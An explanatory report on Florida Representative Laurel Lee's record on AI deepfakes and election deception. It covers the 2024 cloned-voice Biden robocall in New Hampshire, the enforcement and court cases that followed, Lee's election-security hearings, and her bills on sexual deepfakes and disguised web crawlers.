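# Laurel Lee on AI-generated deepfakes and deception in US elections

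## Lee's role in election policy and the 2024 Biden robocall

Laurel Lee is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Florida and chairs the House Subcommittee on Elections. Before she entered Congress, she oversaw Florida's elections. Cheap software that imitates a person's voice or face has spread during her time in the House. Her record on AI-made deception deals more with election security and sexual deepfakes than with AI imitations of candidates.

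Lee had worked as a federal prosecutor and a public defender when Governor Rick Scott appointed her in 2013 to the state circuit court in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. Governor Ron DeSantis made her Florida's secretary of state in January 2019. She held that office through the 2020 election, in which Floridians cast more than 11 million ballots. She resigned in May 2022 to run for the House and took her seat in January 2023. The subcommittee she chairs is part of the Committee on House Administration, which is responsible for federal election law. In February 2024 she also joined the House AI task force, a bipartisan group of 24 members that studied AI policy that year.

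In most states the secretary of state is the chief election officer. The work is largely administrative. In Florida, the secretary's department maintains the statewide voter roll, certifies voting equipment and issues guidance to the 67 county supervisors of elections, who run the polling places and count the ballots. But a secretary of state also has to correct false information that reaches voters. This duty was important in New Hampshire in January 2024, when thousands of voters received phone calls from what sounded like President Joe Biden.

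### Deepfakes and what they can falsify

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to make a person appear to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. The software typically learns the voice from recordings and then reads out any text the user types. Someone listening by phone has no picture to check the voice against.

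Of the ways such a tool might be used in an election, spreading false instructions about when, where or how to vote is the oldest, and it doesn't require AI. On the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or synthetic message) told people that voting would take place a day later, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). Candidate impersonation makes a candidate appear to say or do something they didn't, and it can do damage without mentioning voting procedure. Fabricated evidence of fraud is meant to undermine trust in the election itself. The Brennan Center's examples are fake footage of wrecked ballot drop boxes and of officials turning eligible voters away.

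Some of these kinds of deception are harder to correct than others. An election office can correct a false polling date in minutes because it knows the date, and a candidate can deny a quotation. A fake video of a broken drop box is harder to answer because someone has to inspect the box. The New Hampshire message combined the first two kinds by faking President Biden's voice to give voters bad advice about whether to vote.

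### The calls of January 21, 2024

At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the 2024 nominating calendar. The state held its primary on January 23 anyway. Biden stayed off the ballot, and local Democrats organized a write-in campaign for him.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, later reconstructed the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), using emails, subpoenas and a recorded interview. On Friday, January 19, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, asked the calling firm Voice Broadcasting for a Sunday-night robocall to about 25,000 numbers. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician familiar with AI tools. The magician ran it through software from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, and emailed back two versions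 at 10:13. Kramer's father sent the $150 fee through a payment app. The Brennan Center noted that the audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

Kramer wrote the script himself. The cloned voice complained that Republicans were urging Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in the Republican primary, and added, "What a bunch of malarkey," a phrase Kramer chose because people associate it with Biden. It then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again.

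Those words imply, but do not state, that a primary vote would use up a voter's November vote. The FCC found that the message conveyed this, and "save your vote" is hard to read otherwise. Still, an implied falsehood is a less clear-cut case than a wrong election date.

To choose a caller ID, Kramer looked up the write-in campaign's political action committee in federal filings, found its treasurer, and told Voice Broadcasting to display her number. The treasurer was Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, Fortune (2024) reported. Kramer told investigators he wanted a New Hampshire number because residents would be more likely to pick up.

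The calls went out on Sunday evening, and the firm had placed 9,581 of them by 7:12 p.m. Sullivan's phone started ringing at about 6:17, and by eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from strangers. When she called one woman back, the woman said that President Biden had just phoned her and that she wanted to come off the list. Sullivan spent that night and the next day correcting the message for as many people as she could, and she reported it to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning.

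David Scanlan, who held the same office in New Hampshire that Lee had held in Florida, described the state's quick response in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that April (Scanlan, 2024, *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*). He, the governor and the attorney general put out a single message that the call was AI-generated and an illegal attempt to confuse voters. Scanlan said heavy press coverage carried the warning. The White House confirmed on the Monday that Biden had not recorded the call.

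Investigators then traced the calls through the phone network. Lingo Telecom, the first carrier in the chain, named Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, which was under the same ownership, and identified Kramer as the client. On February 6, federal and state officials sent the companies cease-and-desist demands.

Kramer did not admit his part until February 26, three days after the magician went to NBC News. He said that he had meant to alert the country to the dangers of AI, but his conduct in the weeks before fits that explanation poorly. The FCC found that he had texted the magician a news story about the calls with the comment "shhhhhhh" and had said that nobody could trace the calls. The magician said publicly that Kramer had asked for their emails to be deleted. Kramer had previously worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination.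 New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that the campaign denied any part in the scheme. Kramer said that he had acted alone.

It is unknown whether the calls kept anybody at home. Scanlan said it was hard to tell, but noted that the primary drew a record Democratic turnout for a year with an incumbent president seeking reelection. That is somewhat reassuring, though it doesn't show what turnout would have been without the calls. He also noted that a human impressionist could have recorded the same message, a point that later arguments about AI legislation have to address. He was worried about how easy the software had made it.

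Lee was already chair of the elections subcommittee when the calls went out, and there is no known public statement by her about them.

### The ruling on AI voices and the unpaid fine

On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law against junk calls. The ruling puts a cloned voice under the same restrictions as any other recorded voice, so a caller may still use one with the recipient's prior consent, although the FCC (2024) announced the ruling as making AI voices in robocalls illegal. Political robocalls to landlines do not need consent, and the Brennan Center observed that Americans over 65 use landlines disproportionately. The ruling also allowed state attorneys general to go after the use of the AI voice itself, where before they had to target the fraud it served.

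In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall law (Inside Global Tech, 2024). It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total for the seriousness of the conduct. Because the offense was displaying someone else's number, the law would have applied even if an impressionist had recorded the message, but not if Kramer had used his own number. Lingo, which faced a proposed $2 million penalty, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers and authenticate caller IDs more strictly.

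Kramer has said he will not pay, and for now he does not have to. In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines in a case brought by phone carriers, because the fines are not binding by themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the recipient owes the money only if the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, which must consider the facts afresh. No interest accrues in the meantime. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so it has until September 2029 in Kramer's case.

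On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, in calls to cellphones without consent. The group argued that current rules are outdated and restrict political speech, and that automated calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Under the proposed waiver, callers would have to offer an opt-out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported that opponents, including Democratic commissioner Anna Gomez, predicted a flood of misleading calls just before the midterms. When the comment period closed in October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the petition, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as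 Comment Period Closes* (2026).

### The criminal trial and the voters' lawsuit

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. On June 13, 2025, a jury in Belknap County acquitted him of all 22.

Kramer did not dispute that he had arranged the calls, but argued that the statutes did not cover them. He said the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, so the voter suppression law did not apply. His lawyers added that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed." This is a guess, though a reasonable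 one, because the jury gave no reasons for its verdict. Much of this defense depended on the unusual status of the 2024 primary and would not be available in an ordinary election. The argument about the missing name could apply more widely, because a cloned voice can be unmistakable even if the message never gives the person's name.

The civil case had a different outcome. In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting organization, sued with its New Hampshire branch and several individual voters. They relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating or coercing voters, the federal robocall law, and state rules for political calls. In March 2025 the federal court in New Hampshire refused to dismiss the case but also denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction. All three companies then settled. Life and Voice Broadcasting both did so through a consent judgment that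 the court approved on May 29, 2025, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025).

Kramer never responded to the suit. On November 20, 2025, the court entered a default judgment against him on all four counts and permanently barred him from running similar schemes. A default judgment is weak precedent because nobody argued the other side, although Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a case page from the advocacy group that served as co-counsel, calls the ruling important precedent. The court's refusal to dismiss the suit, an issue that two of the companies had argued, is probably more useful to future plaintiffs. The court also awarded three voters a total of $22,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer told a reporter he would not pay that either, because a jury had already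 acquitted him. His acquittal does not settle the civil claims, which have a lower standard of proof and rested on different laws.

### Who can act at the federal level

No single federal agency is responsible for policing deception in elections. The FCC's authority depends on how a message is transmitted. It can punish spoofed calls and regulate broadcasters, but a fake video on a social media site is usually outside its jurisdiction. In 2024 it opened a rulemaking on AI in political ads. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) covers both that rulemaking and the Kramer penalty.

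The Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance law, which forbids candidates and their agents to pose as a rival's campaign in order to damage it. In September 2024 the commission decided, without writing a new rule, that this ban applies to AI as it does to any other method. The ban probably would not have applied to Kramer if he was telling the truth about working only for himself.

Two other agencies help election officials but do not police speech and cannot fine the maker of a deepfake. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) gives states grants, guidance and voluntary standards for voting systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has helped states protect their election systems from attack. Through training, exercises, funds and plans, the agencies help election offices prepare for attacks and false messages. Lee has taken up this preparedness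 in her hearings.

Only Congress can fill the remaining gaps with new federal law, and the robocall prompted several bills. In the House, the Committee on House Administration handles election law, and Lee chairs its elections subcommittee. She now also sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over the FCC and the robocall statute.

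## Lee's hearings on election security and officials' preparedness

Between December 2023 and July 2026, Lee took part in at least six congressional hearings that dealt with AI, elections or both, but none was about AI in elections. Three took place before the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA. Lee sat on that committee in her first term. She chaired the other three in her elections subcommittee, whose parent committee oversees the EAC. Members usually get five minutes each to question witnesses, and a colleague may already have asked what they wanted to ask, so a member's failure to raise a topic is weak evidence of what that member thinks.

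### AI and CISA, December 2023

On December 12, 2023, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee met to discuss what President Biden's new executive order on AI required of CISA. Eric Swalwell of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said in his opening remarks that deepfakes were getting cheaper and better, and that they could help foreign adversaries pose as public figures and could change election outcomes, according to the committee's official record, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

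Lee spent her time on attacks against infrastructure, according to the lightly edited text of the question rounds that Miller (2023) published in *Transcript*. She began with reports of a Chinese cyberattack on the United States and asked Alex Stamos, of the security firm SentinelOne, how AI-written malware could get into a network with no connection to the internet. He cited Stuxnet, a virus built to sabotage an Iranian nuclear plant. One theory is that it spread widely among ordinary Iranians until somebody plugged an infected device into the closed network.

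Lee then asked Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM, who had argued that some attacks will always succeed, how CISA should measure resilience. Moore replied that the field relied too much on compliance checks and lists of known threats, and that operators of critical infrastructure needed a shared, up-to-date picture of attacks. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara told Lee that CISA could do more to help organizations keep working while their systems are down. In a second round, Lee asked about bounties for people who find software flaws and about a ban on ransom payments to hackers. Stamos said such a ban would bring six months of "carnage" and that state and local governments would need grants beforehand to modernize their networks.

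Much of this applies to county election offices, which are small and hold data that hackers want, but none of it was about elections. Rob Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat who spoke directly after Lee in both rounds, asked the questions about elections, including what specific risk AI posed to election security. Stamos thought people worried too much about a single fake video of a presidential candidate, because every news organization would check it. He was more concerned about the volume of content AI could produce. He said Russia had to fill a building in St. Petersburg with English speakers in 2016, but a couple of people with a graphics card could now produce as much.

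The fake Biden call in New Hampshire came less than six weeks later and fit only part of that prediction. News organizations exposed it quickly, but it reached people's phones before any reporter could check it, and making it took one recording and didn't require a troll farm.

Menendez also asked how CISA could help election officials. Stamos answered that the coalition that had protected the 2018, 2020 and 2022 elections had "fallen apart" because of House investigations and lawsuits over the government's contacts with social media companies. He thought some of the objections were legitimate, and he wanted Congress to write down what officials may not say to those companies while making clear that the FBI can still warn Facebook about an account run from Iran. He also asked Congress to reaffirm the role of CISA and the information-sharing centers, which warn the country's roughly 10,000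 election officials about threats.

Another Democrat, Troy Carter of Louisiana, described a social media video in which a convincing imitation of the president gave a message. He asked how the public could know that an official announcing a disaster was real. Stamos said that detecting fakes was technically hard and that using AI in political advertising was legal. O'Neill recommended giving people an easy way to check whether a message is authentic. Near the end, Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, asked about AI that lets someone fraudulently pose as another person, a question easily misattributed to Laurel Lee because of their similar surnames.

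### Two hearings in the spring of 2024

On January 30, 2024, nine days after the New Hampshire robocalls, the Committee on House Administration met to discuss how Congress itself was using AI. Both its Republican chairman, Bryan Steil, and its senior Democrat, Joseph Morelle, cited the calls. The committee held a hearing on the coming general election on September 11.

Lee asked her most direct question about federal help for election officials on April 16, at a hearing on the Department of Homeland Security's budget. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request* (2024) lists her as present, and Forbes (2024) posted her five-minute exchange with Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary of homeland security. After asking about chemical plant security, she asked what CISA did to help state and local officials defend election infrastructure against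 foreign and domestic adversaries.

Mayorkas answered that CISA trained officials to recognize threats and shared best practices, and that the department had made election security one of six priority areas in some of its grant programs so that states and localities would spend money on it. Lee then moved on to a recent breach of CISA's systems and the department's work against child exploitation. Neither Lee nor Mayorkas mentioned AI or the robocall. Lee had asked about threats to infrastructure, which usually means voting machines, voter rolls and networks. A false phone call doesn't damage any of these, though training to recognize threats could still cover such calls.

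The May 22 hearing was about AI and homeland security, but several members used it to ask about the November election, as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025) shows. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat who spoke immediately before Lee, raised the New Hampshire robocall and said that it had been "identified, stopped, and investigated." This overstated the response, since thousands of the calls had gone out before any official could act. Garcia worried most that clerks in small towns lacked both the money and the expertise to deal with AI.

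Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, replied with a practical proposal. Federal bodies already had a network for telling local election offices about cyber threats, and he wanted them to use it for AI threats too, both to warn of particular attacks or false stories and to teach officials what to expect. His examples of such threats were fake information about polling places, emails tailored to trick a particular employee, and large numbers of machine-written public records requests that could overwhelm an office.

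Lee asked Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks how machine learning could improve cyber defense. He said it could sort through the huge number of alerts that security staff receive. After the SolarWinds hack, in which Russia got into many networks through a software supplier, he had found that some victims' systems had detected the attack, but nobody noticed the alerts among all the others.

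In her second question, Lee said that a law requiring organizations to publish how they use AI to defend their networks could give attackers "a roadmap." Sikorski thought close oversight suited uses of AI such as judging loan applications but could slow down cyber defense. The exchange has little bearing on labels for AI-made campaign ads, which tell voters what they are looking at and don't help hackers. Lee finished by asking about "secure by design," the principle of building security into software from the start.

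Other members also asked about elections. Dan Goldman, a Democrat, asked how prepared the country was for deepfakes, and Sikorski said his company did not concentrate on them. Ajay Amlani of iProov, which does focus on them, said CISA had not asked for its help. Laperruque added that deepfakes also help dishonest politicians, who can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Timothy Kennedy, another Democrat, asked whether CISA could authenticate what voters see online. Laperruque thought this would be much harder than warning election offices.

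Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, shared Democrats' concern and asked about candidates who "look like they are saying something that they are not." He wanted a tool that would let people check a video for themselves, without government regulation. Amlani suggested attaching the creator's verified identity to a video and mentioned watermarks, which are signals embedded in a file to show where it came from.

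### The secretaries of state, April 2025

Lee, a former secretary of state, was chairing her subcommittee by April 8, 2025, when it heard from the secretaries of state of Alabama, Louisiana, Ohio, Idaho and Connecticut about the 2024 election. The transcript is the Committee on House Administration's *Revisiting the 2024 Election with Secretaries of State* (2025).

Lee's opening statement was about accurate voter rolls, prompt results and the SAVE Act, a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote. She asked Wes Allen of Alabama about an agreement to compare voter rolls with Florida and other states. He said such exchanges had identified more than 40,000 people registered both in Alabama and elsewhere. She asked Nancy Landry of Louisiana whether new limits on collecting other people's absentee ballots had burdened voters, and Landry said they had not.

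Lee asked Frank LaRose of Ohio how early processing of mail ballots affects confidence. Ohio's bipartisan teams open and check the ballots as they arrive, so officials can report those votes first on election night. The state had counted 90 percent of its vote by 11 p.m. and the rest of the ballots in hand by about 3 a.m. She linked quick results to public trust, as she often does when she talks about Florida. Stamos made a similar point in 2023, when he said California's slow count makes people think somebody is stealing the election. A fast count leaves less time for fabricated evidence of fraud to spread before there is a result, but it doesn't help a voter who received a false instruction the day before the election.

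Only Morelle mentioned AI aloud. In his opening statement he listed it among the problems Congress should address, along with disinformation and foreign influence, but he did not ask the secretaries about it. He asked Stephanie Thomas of Connecticut about misinformation, and she described regular press briefings, visits to more than 100 community groups and a social media campaign showing people where to find reliable information. Even so, she kept getting emails telling her to disconnect the state's voting equipment from the internet, though it has never been connected.

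Connecticut had also run joint training for election workers and the police, including drills for emergencies at polling places. Thomas's program was the closest thing the secretaries described to preparation for a deepfake, although she did not present it that way.

### The May 2026 statement

On May 20, 2026, Lee's subcommittee held a hearing on best practices in election security, with leaders of the EAC among the witnesses. Her opening statement, as published by the Committee on House Administration, is her fullest recent account of how states should prepare. It covers cyberattacks, physical threats and observers but does not mention AI, deepfakes or false messages to voters.

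She began with the EAC's grants, testing and guidance. The agency's Voluntary Voting System Guidelines set a baseline of security, accuracy and accessibility for new voting machines. A newer program, E-STEP, evaluates other equipment, such as the electronic pollbooks that workers use to check voters in and the systems that report results. States can choose whether to follow either set of standards.

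Lee then praised work by the states. In 2024 the University of South Florida hosted a tabletop exercise on cyber threats to elections, in which county supervisors of elections, the FBI and local police talked through a simulated crisis and decided what each of them would do. North Dakota has a shared statewide computer network that spreads warnings quickly among state agencies, cities and counties. In North Carolina the National Guard and the emergency management agency watch for cyber threats together. Several states had bought tamper seals, monitoring systems and backup power for polling places, and Lee noted that federal election grants can pay for these.

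Lee spoke last about observers, whose presence she said builds trust and lets information travel quickly. She returned to the subject in July 2026, at the subcommittee's hearing on election observation. In her opening statement, also published by the Committee on House Administration, she pointed out that the Constitution makes each chamber of Congress the judge of its own members' elections. The committee therefore sends trained staff to watch close House races and record what they see. She did not mention AI in that statement either.

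### How the measures would work against a cloned voice

On the Sunday before an election, thousands of people in a Florida county might get a call in what sounds like their election supervisor's voice, telling them that their polling place has moved. Some of the measures Lee described would help with this much more than others.

Equipment standards would help least, because the call does not involve voting machines or pollbooks. They would matter if the attacker also attacked the county's computers, since an accurate pollbook, for example, lets a worker send a confused voter to the right place. The physical upgrades are similarly limited, because backup power keeps a polling place open but does not redirect a voter who has gone to the wrong building.

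The tabletop exercise is the most promising of the measures. In the first hours after a false call, officials need to know who will confirm that the message is fake, who will tell the press, and who will ask the phone companies to trace the calls. New Hampshire's leaders settled these questions quickly in 2024, and officials who have already worked through a crisis together are more likely to do the same. The South Florida exercise brought together many of the right people, but unlike a plan for a hacked network, a plan for countering a lie told directly to voters would also need television stations, community groups and someone the public will recognize and believe.

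North Dakota's network would alert every election office in the state within minutes, but the offices would still have to reach the voters. That is the weak point in any response to a robocall, because the false message goes straight to each person's phone while the correction usually goes out through the news. Some people who hear the call will never hear the correction. Telling voters well in advance that the county never changes a polling place by phone would probably protect more of them than a fast response.

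Observers could respond only after voters had been deceived. They might notice and report people arriving at the wrong place, but they cannot see those who stayed home. They could be more useful against fabricated evidence of fraud. If a fake video showed poll workers turning voters away, a trained observer who had been in the room all day could contradict it with written notes. Lee did not make this argument in either statement, though it follows from her case for keeping an objective record.

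Grants could pay for nearly all of this, including exercises, public notices and staff to answer the phones, but the uses Lee gave as examples were physical. A county could follow every recommendation in her May statement and still have no plan for responding to a cloned voice, though it would have some of the working relationships it needed to develop such a plan.

### The dispute over federal money and CISA

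Local preparation depends partly on federal support, which has shrunk. Congress provided $380 million in election security grants in 2018 and $425 million in 2020, but only $55 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025. The 2025 grants average less than $300,000 per state or territory, and a state such as Florida has to divide its share among dozens of county offices.

At the April 2025 hearing, Morelle said that Congress had consistently failed to fund elections properly, and Terri Sewell of Alabama, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, spoke of chronic underfunding. Thomas, the only Democrat among the secretaries, also asked for continual funding. The Republican secretaries instead wanted better access to federal citizenship and death records, and Phil McGrane of Idaho asked Congress to invest in a citizenship database designed for checking voter rolls. Lee also presented the SAVE Act as a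 resource for states because it would give them free access to federal databases. Election offices need accurate rolls, but accurate rolls do not protect against deepfakes.

Morelle accused the Trump administration of making elections less secure by attacking and defunding CISA, an FBI task force on foreign influence and the information-sharing center for election offices. Nobody at the hearing answered him. No member, including Morelle, asked the five secretaries, who were best placed to judge his claim, how losing those services had affected their states.

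The White House proposed to cut CISA's budget by $491 million, arguing that the agency had gone beyond its job. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 said that CISA's programs on misinformation had been used to violate Americans' right to free speech. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who had chaired the December 2023 hearing, pressed Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, on what would be cut. Only $20 million of the total had gone to election security, and he said the other $471 million was unexplained, according to MeriTalk's *Noem Sheds Little Light on Proposed $491M of CISA Cuts*. His question showed some Republican doubt about the size of the cut, but it concerned the part unrelated to elections.

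The two sides were partly arguing about different activities. Republicans objected to officials flagging posts to social media companies, but much of CISA's work for election offices was technical, such as training staff and passing on warnings about hackers. Officials can warn county clerks that a cloned voice is giving out a false polling place without anyone having to take down a post. Such a warning has to reach thousands of small offices, and the center that Morelle named was the main channel for that. In 2024, Laperruque had proposed sending AI warnings through the same network.

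Lee did not respond to Morelle's remarks about CISA at the hearing. In her May 2026 statement on federal resources, she mentioned the EAC but not CISA, two years after asking Mayorkas what CISA did for election officials. The simplest explanation is that her subcommittee's parent committee oversees the EAC but not CISA. However, the EAC has never had a staff of security specialists like CISA's.

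## Lee's task force work and her bills on deepfakes and disclosure

On February 20, 2024, a month after the fake Biden calls, the House's party leaders named Lee to their new AI task force. She was one of its twelve Republicans. Two of its twelve Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, later worked with her on bills about sexual deepfakes and software that disguises itself online.

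### The task force and its report

Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced that the task force would study how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and what safeguards the country might need. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. It was to write a report with principles, recommendations and policy proposals, in consultation with the committees that handle legislation. The task force could not send a bill to the House floor itself.

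Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, expected its work to cover elections, along with safety, health care and civil rights, according to FedScoop's *House leaders announce new, bipartisan AI task force*. A notice on Lee's campaign website about her appointment listed deepfakes and the spread of misinformation among the threats the task force would study.

The task force delivered its report to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, on December 17, 2024, six weeks after the general election (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). The report has a chapter on faked content, titled "Content Authenticity," but no chapter on elections (Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, 2024). It does not appear to make any recommendations specifically about elections.

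On deepfakes, the task force concluded that no single technical method is best for authenticating content, which means establishing where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin, but websites often strip it out. An AI company can hide a watermark in its model's output, but a forger can choose a program that doesn't add one. Detection software can look for traces of AI in a file, but it sometimes misses AI-generated files and flags real ones.

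The signed record is probably the most useful of these for a campaign, because reporters could use it to confirm that a video really came from the candidate. A missing record would prove little, since most genuine footage has none either, and a signed record would not have helped the people who answered the calls in New Hampshire.

### Lee's approach to AI rules

Lee described the AI legislation she expected from Congress in an early 2025 conversation with Punchbowl News, which Dille reported for MeriTalk. She said Congress wanted to encourage innovation and avoid overregulating while creating guardrails. It would most likely work on best practices and standards, and she suggested a role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as writing a standard for model cards, which are public summaries of what an AI model is, what it can do and where it fails. This would provide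 some transparency about when AI is being used and for what purpose.

Lee ruled out a more intrusive approach. "We don't need to be looking at somebody's algorithms," she said, because that would not be a productive use of Congress. She was partly predicting what could pass, so her remarks don't fully describe what she would like. But she was similarly wary of exposing how systems work internally in May 2024, when she warned that forcing organizations to publish how they defend their networks could help attackers.

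Election officials already know this approach to regulation. NIST helps the EAC develop its voluntary guidelines for voting machines, and many states have written those guidelines into law. A model card standard could spread in a similar way if governments and large companies refused to buy software without a model card.

A model card is meant for people who choose or study an AI system. The card for a voice generator could state whether the company checks that speakers have consented to having their voices cloned, which would help a regulator or a careful customer. The magician who made the Biden recording already knew what his software did, and the voters who heard the recording had no reason to look up a model card. Telling them that the voice was artificial would take a requirement to label the message itself. In her reported remarks, Lee did not discuss such labels.

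### The DEFIANCE Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Lee was much more specific about sexual deepfakes. In the same conversation, she said the subject had quickly won "consensus support" in the task force and she expected to reintroduce a bill on it with Ocasio-Cortez. They reintroduced the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act, or DEFIANCE Act, on May 21, 2025, with Ocasio-Cortez as the formal sponsor and Lee as the Republican lead.

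The bill builds on a 2022 law that lets people sue in federal court when someone shares a real intimate image of them without consent. It would extend that right to an "intimate digital forgery," in effect a sexual deepfake. According to Policy Soup's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, the person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed the forgery, produced it, possessed it with intent to disclose it, or solicited or received it. This breadth matters because different people may order, make and post a deepfake.

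A successful plaintiff could collect a fixed sum of $150,000 without proving a financial loss, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The plaintiff could instead seek compensation for the actual harm. Courts could also order the defendant to delete the material and stop sharing it. The bill would leave existing state and tribal laws in place and allow new ones that protect victims at least as well, according to PRIA's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*.

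The TAKE IT DOWN Act has been law since May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. The penalty is up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult. Since May 2026, social media sites and similar platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, enforces that duty. The law gives victims no right to sue the person responsible, so they depend on prosecutors to bring charges and on platforms to take the image down. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue.

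Paris Hilton, the media personality, has campaigned for the bill with Lee and Ocasio-Cortez. Hilton (2026), in *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough*, counted more than 105,000 sexual deepfakes of herself online, of which more than 74,000 had been taken down. She found them with the help of Loti, a company that sells such searches and employs her as its chief advocacy officer, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, the numbers illustrate her argument that takedowns aren't enough. Nearly a third of the deepfakes were still online even though she had a professional team, and removing them would not penalize anyone for making them.

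Lee made a similar case in a November 18, 2026 post that Votewiser's *Laurel M. Lee FL Republican Representative* reproduces: "The images may be fake, but the victims are real." She said the DEFIANCE Act builds on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A day earlier on Fox News, when the anchor John Roberts raised First Amendment concerns, she answered, "This is not speech." Courts may not accept this as a general rule, since an image can be protected expression even when it is false or offensive. Lawmakers have a stronger argument that the bill covers only sexual images of identifiable people who did not consent. Lee was talking about those images, and her answer doesn't extend to a fake political speech.

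### The stalled House vote

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* shows that the House received the bill the same day and has held it "at the desk" since. A bill at the desk has not gone to a committee, so House leaders could bring it up for a vote directly. The House's own version is in the Judiciary Committee. In the previous Congress, the Senate passed an earlier DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

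DeFrank (2026) reported at the end of July, in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*, that Ocasio-Cortez has said the bill is frozen because her name is on it. A week earlier, Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny her a success before a possible run for president in 2028. That account is second-hand and depends on unnamed sources, and Ocasio-Cortez is not a neutral witness. It is still plausible, because no senator objected to the bill and a Republican is leading it in the House.

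On November 17, 2026, ten months after her previous appearance at the Capitol, Hilton returned to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Lee and Ocasio-Cortez joined her. The House had still not voted by early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks what members of Congress have said about the bill. It lists eight members as supporters, none as opponents, and the other 525 as not on record. Those figures understate the bill's support because the site counts only explicit statements, not votes. If the House does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

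### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Lee's other bill in this area is about disclosure by software. A web crawler is a program that visits websites automatically and copies what it finds. Search engines use crawlers to index pages, and AI companies use them to collect text and images for their models. Some crawlers are accurately identified by a "user-agent string," a line of text sent to the website that says what kind of program is visiting. Others are disguised as an ordinary person's browser so that the site will let them in.

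Lee introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) on July 23, 2026, with Foushee and Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican. In her office's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), Lee said that website operators often cannot tell who is visiting or whether a disguised bot is copying their content. Most of the listed supporters are news publishers, including The New York Times, News Corp and the Tampa Bay Times, but Reddit also backs the bill. Publishers say that AI companies copy their journalism without permission and then compete with them.

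The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), in the draft text that Lee's office posted, classifies a bot as a stealth bot if it visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. The disclosure must include what the bot's operator plans to do with the content, such as indexing it for search or training an AI model. The bot must make the disclosure when it requests access, in a form the website's operator can read.

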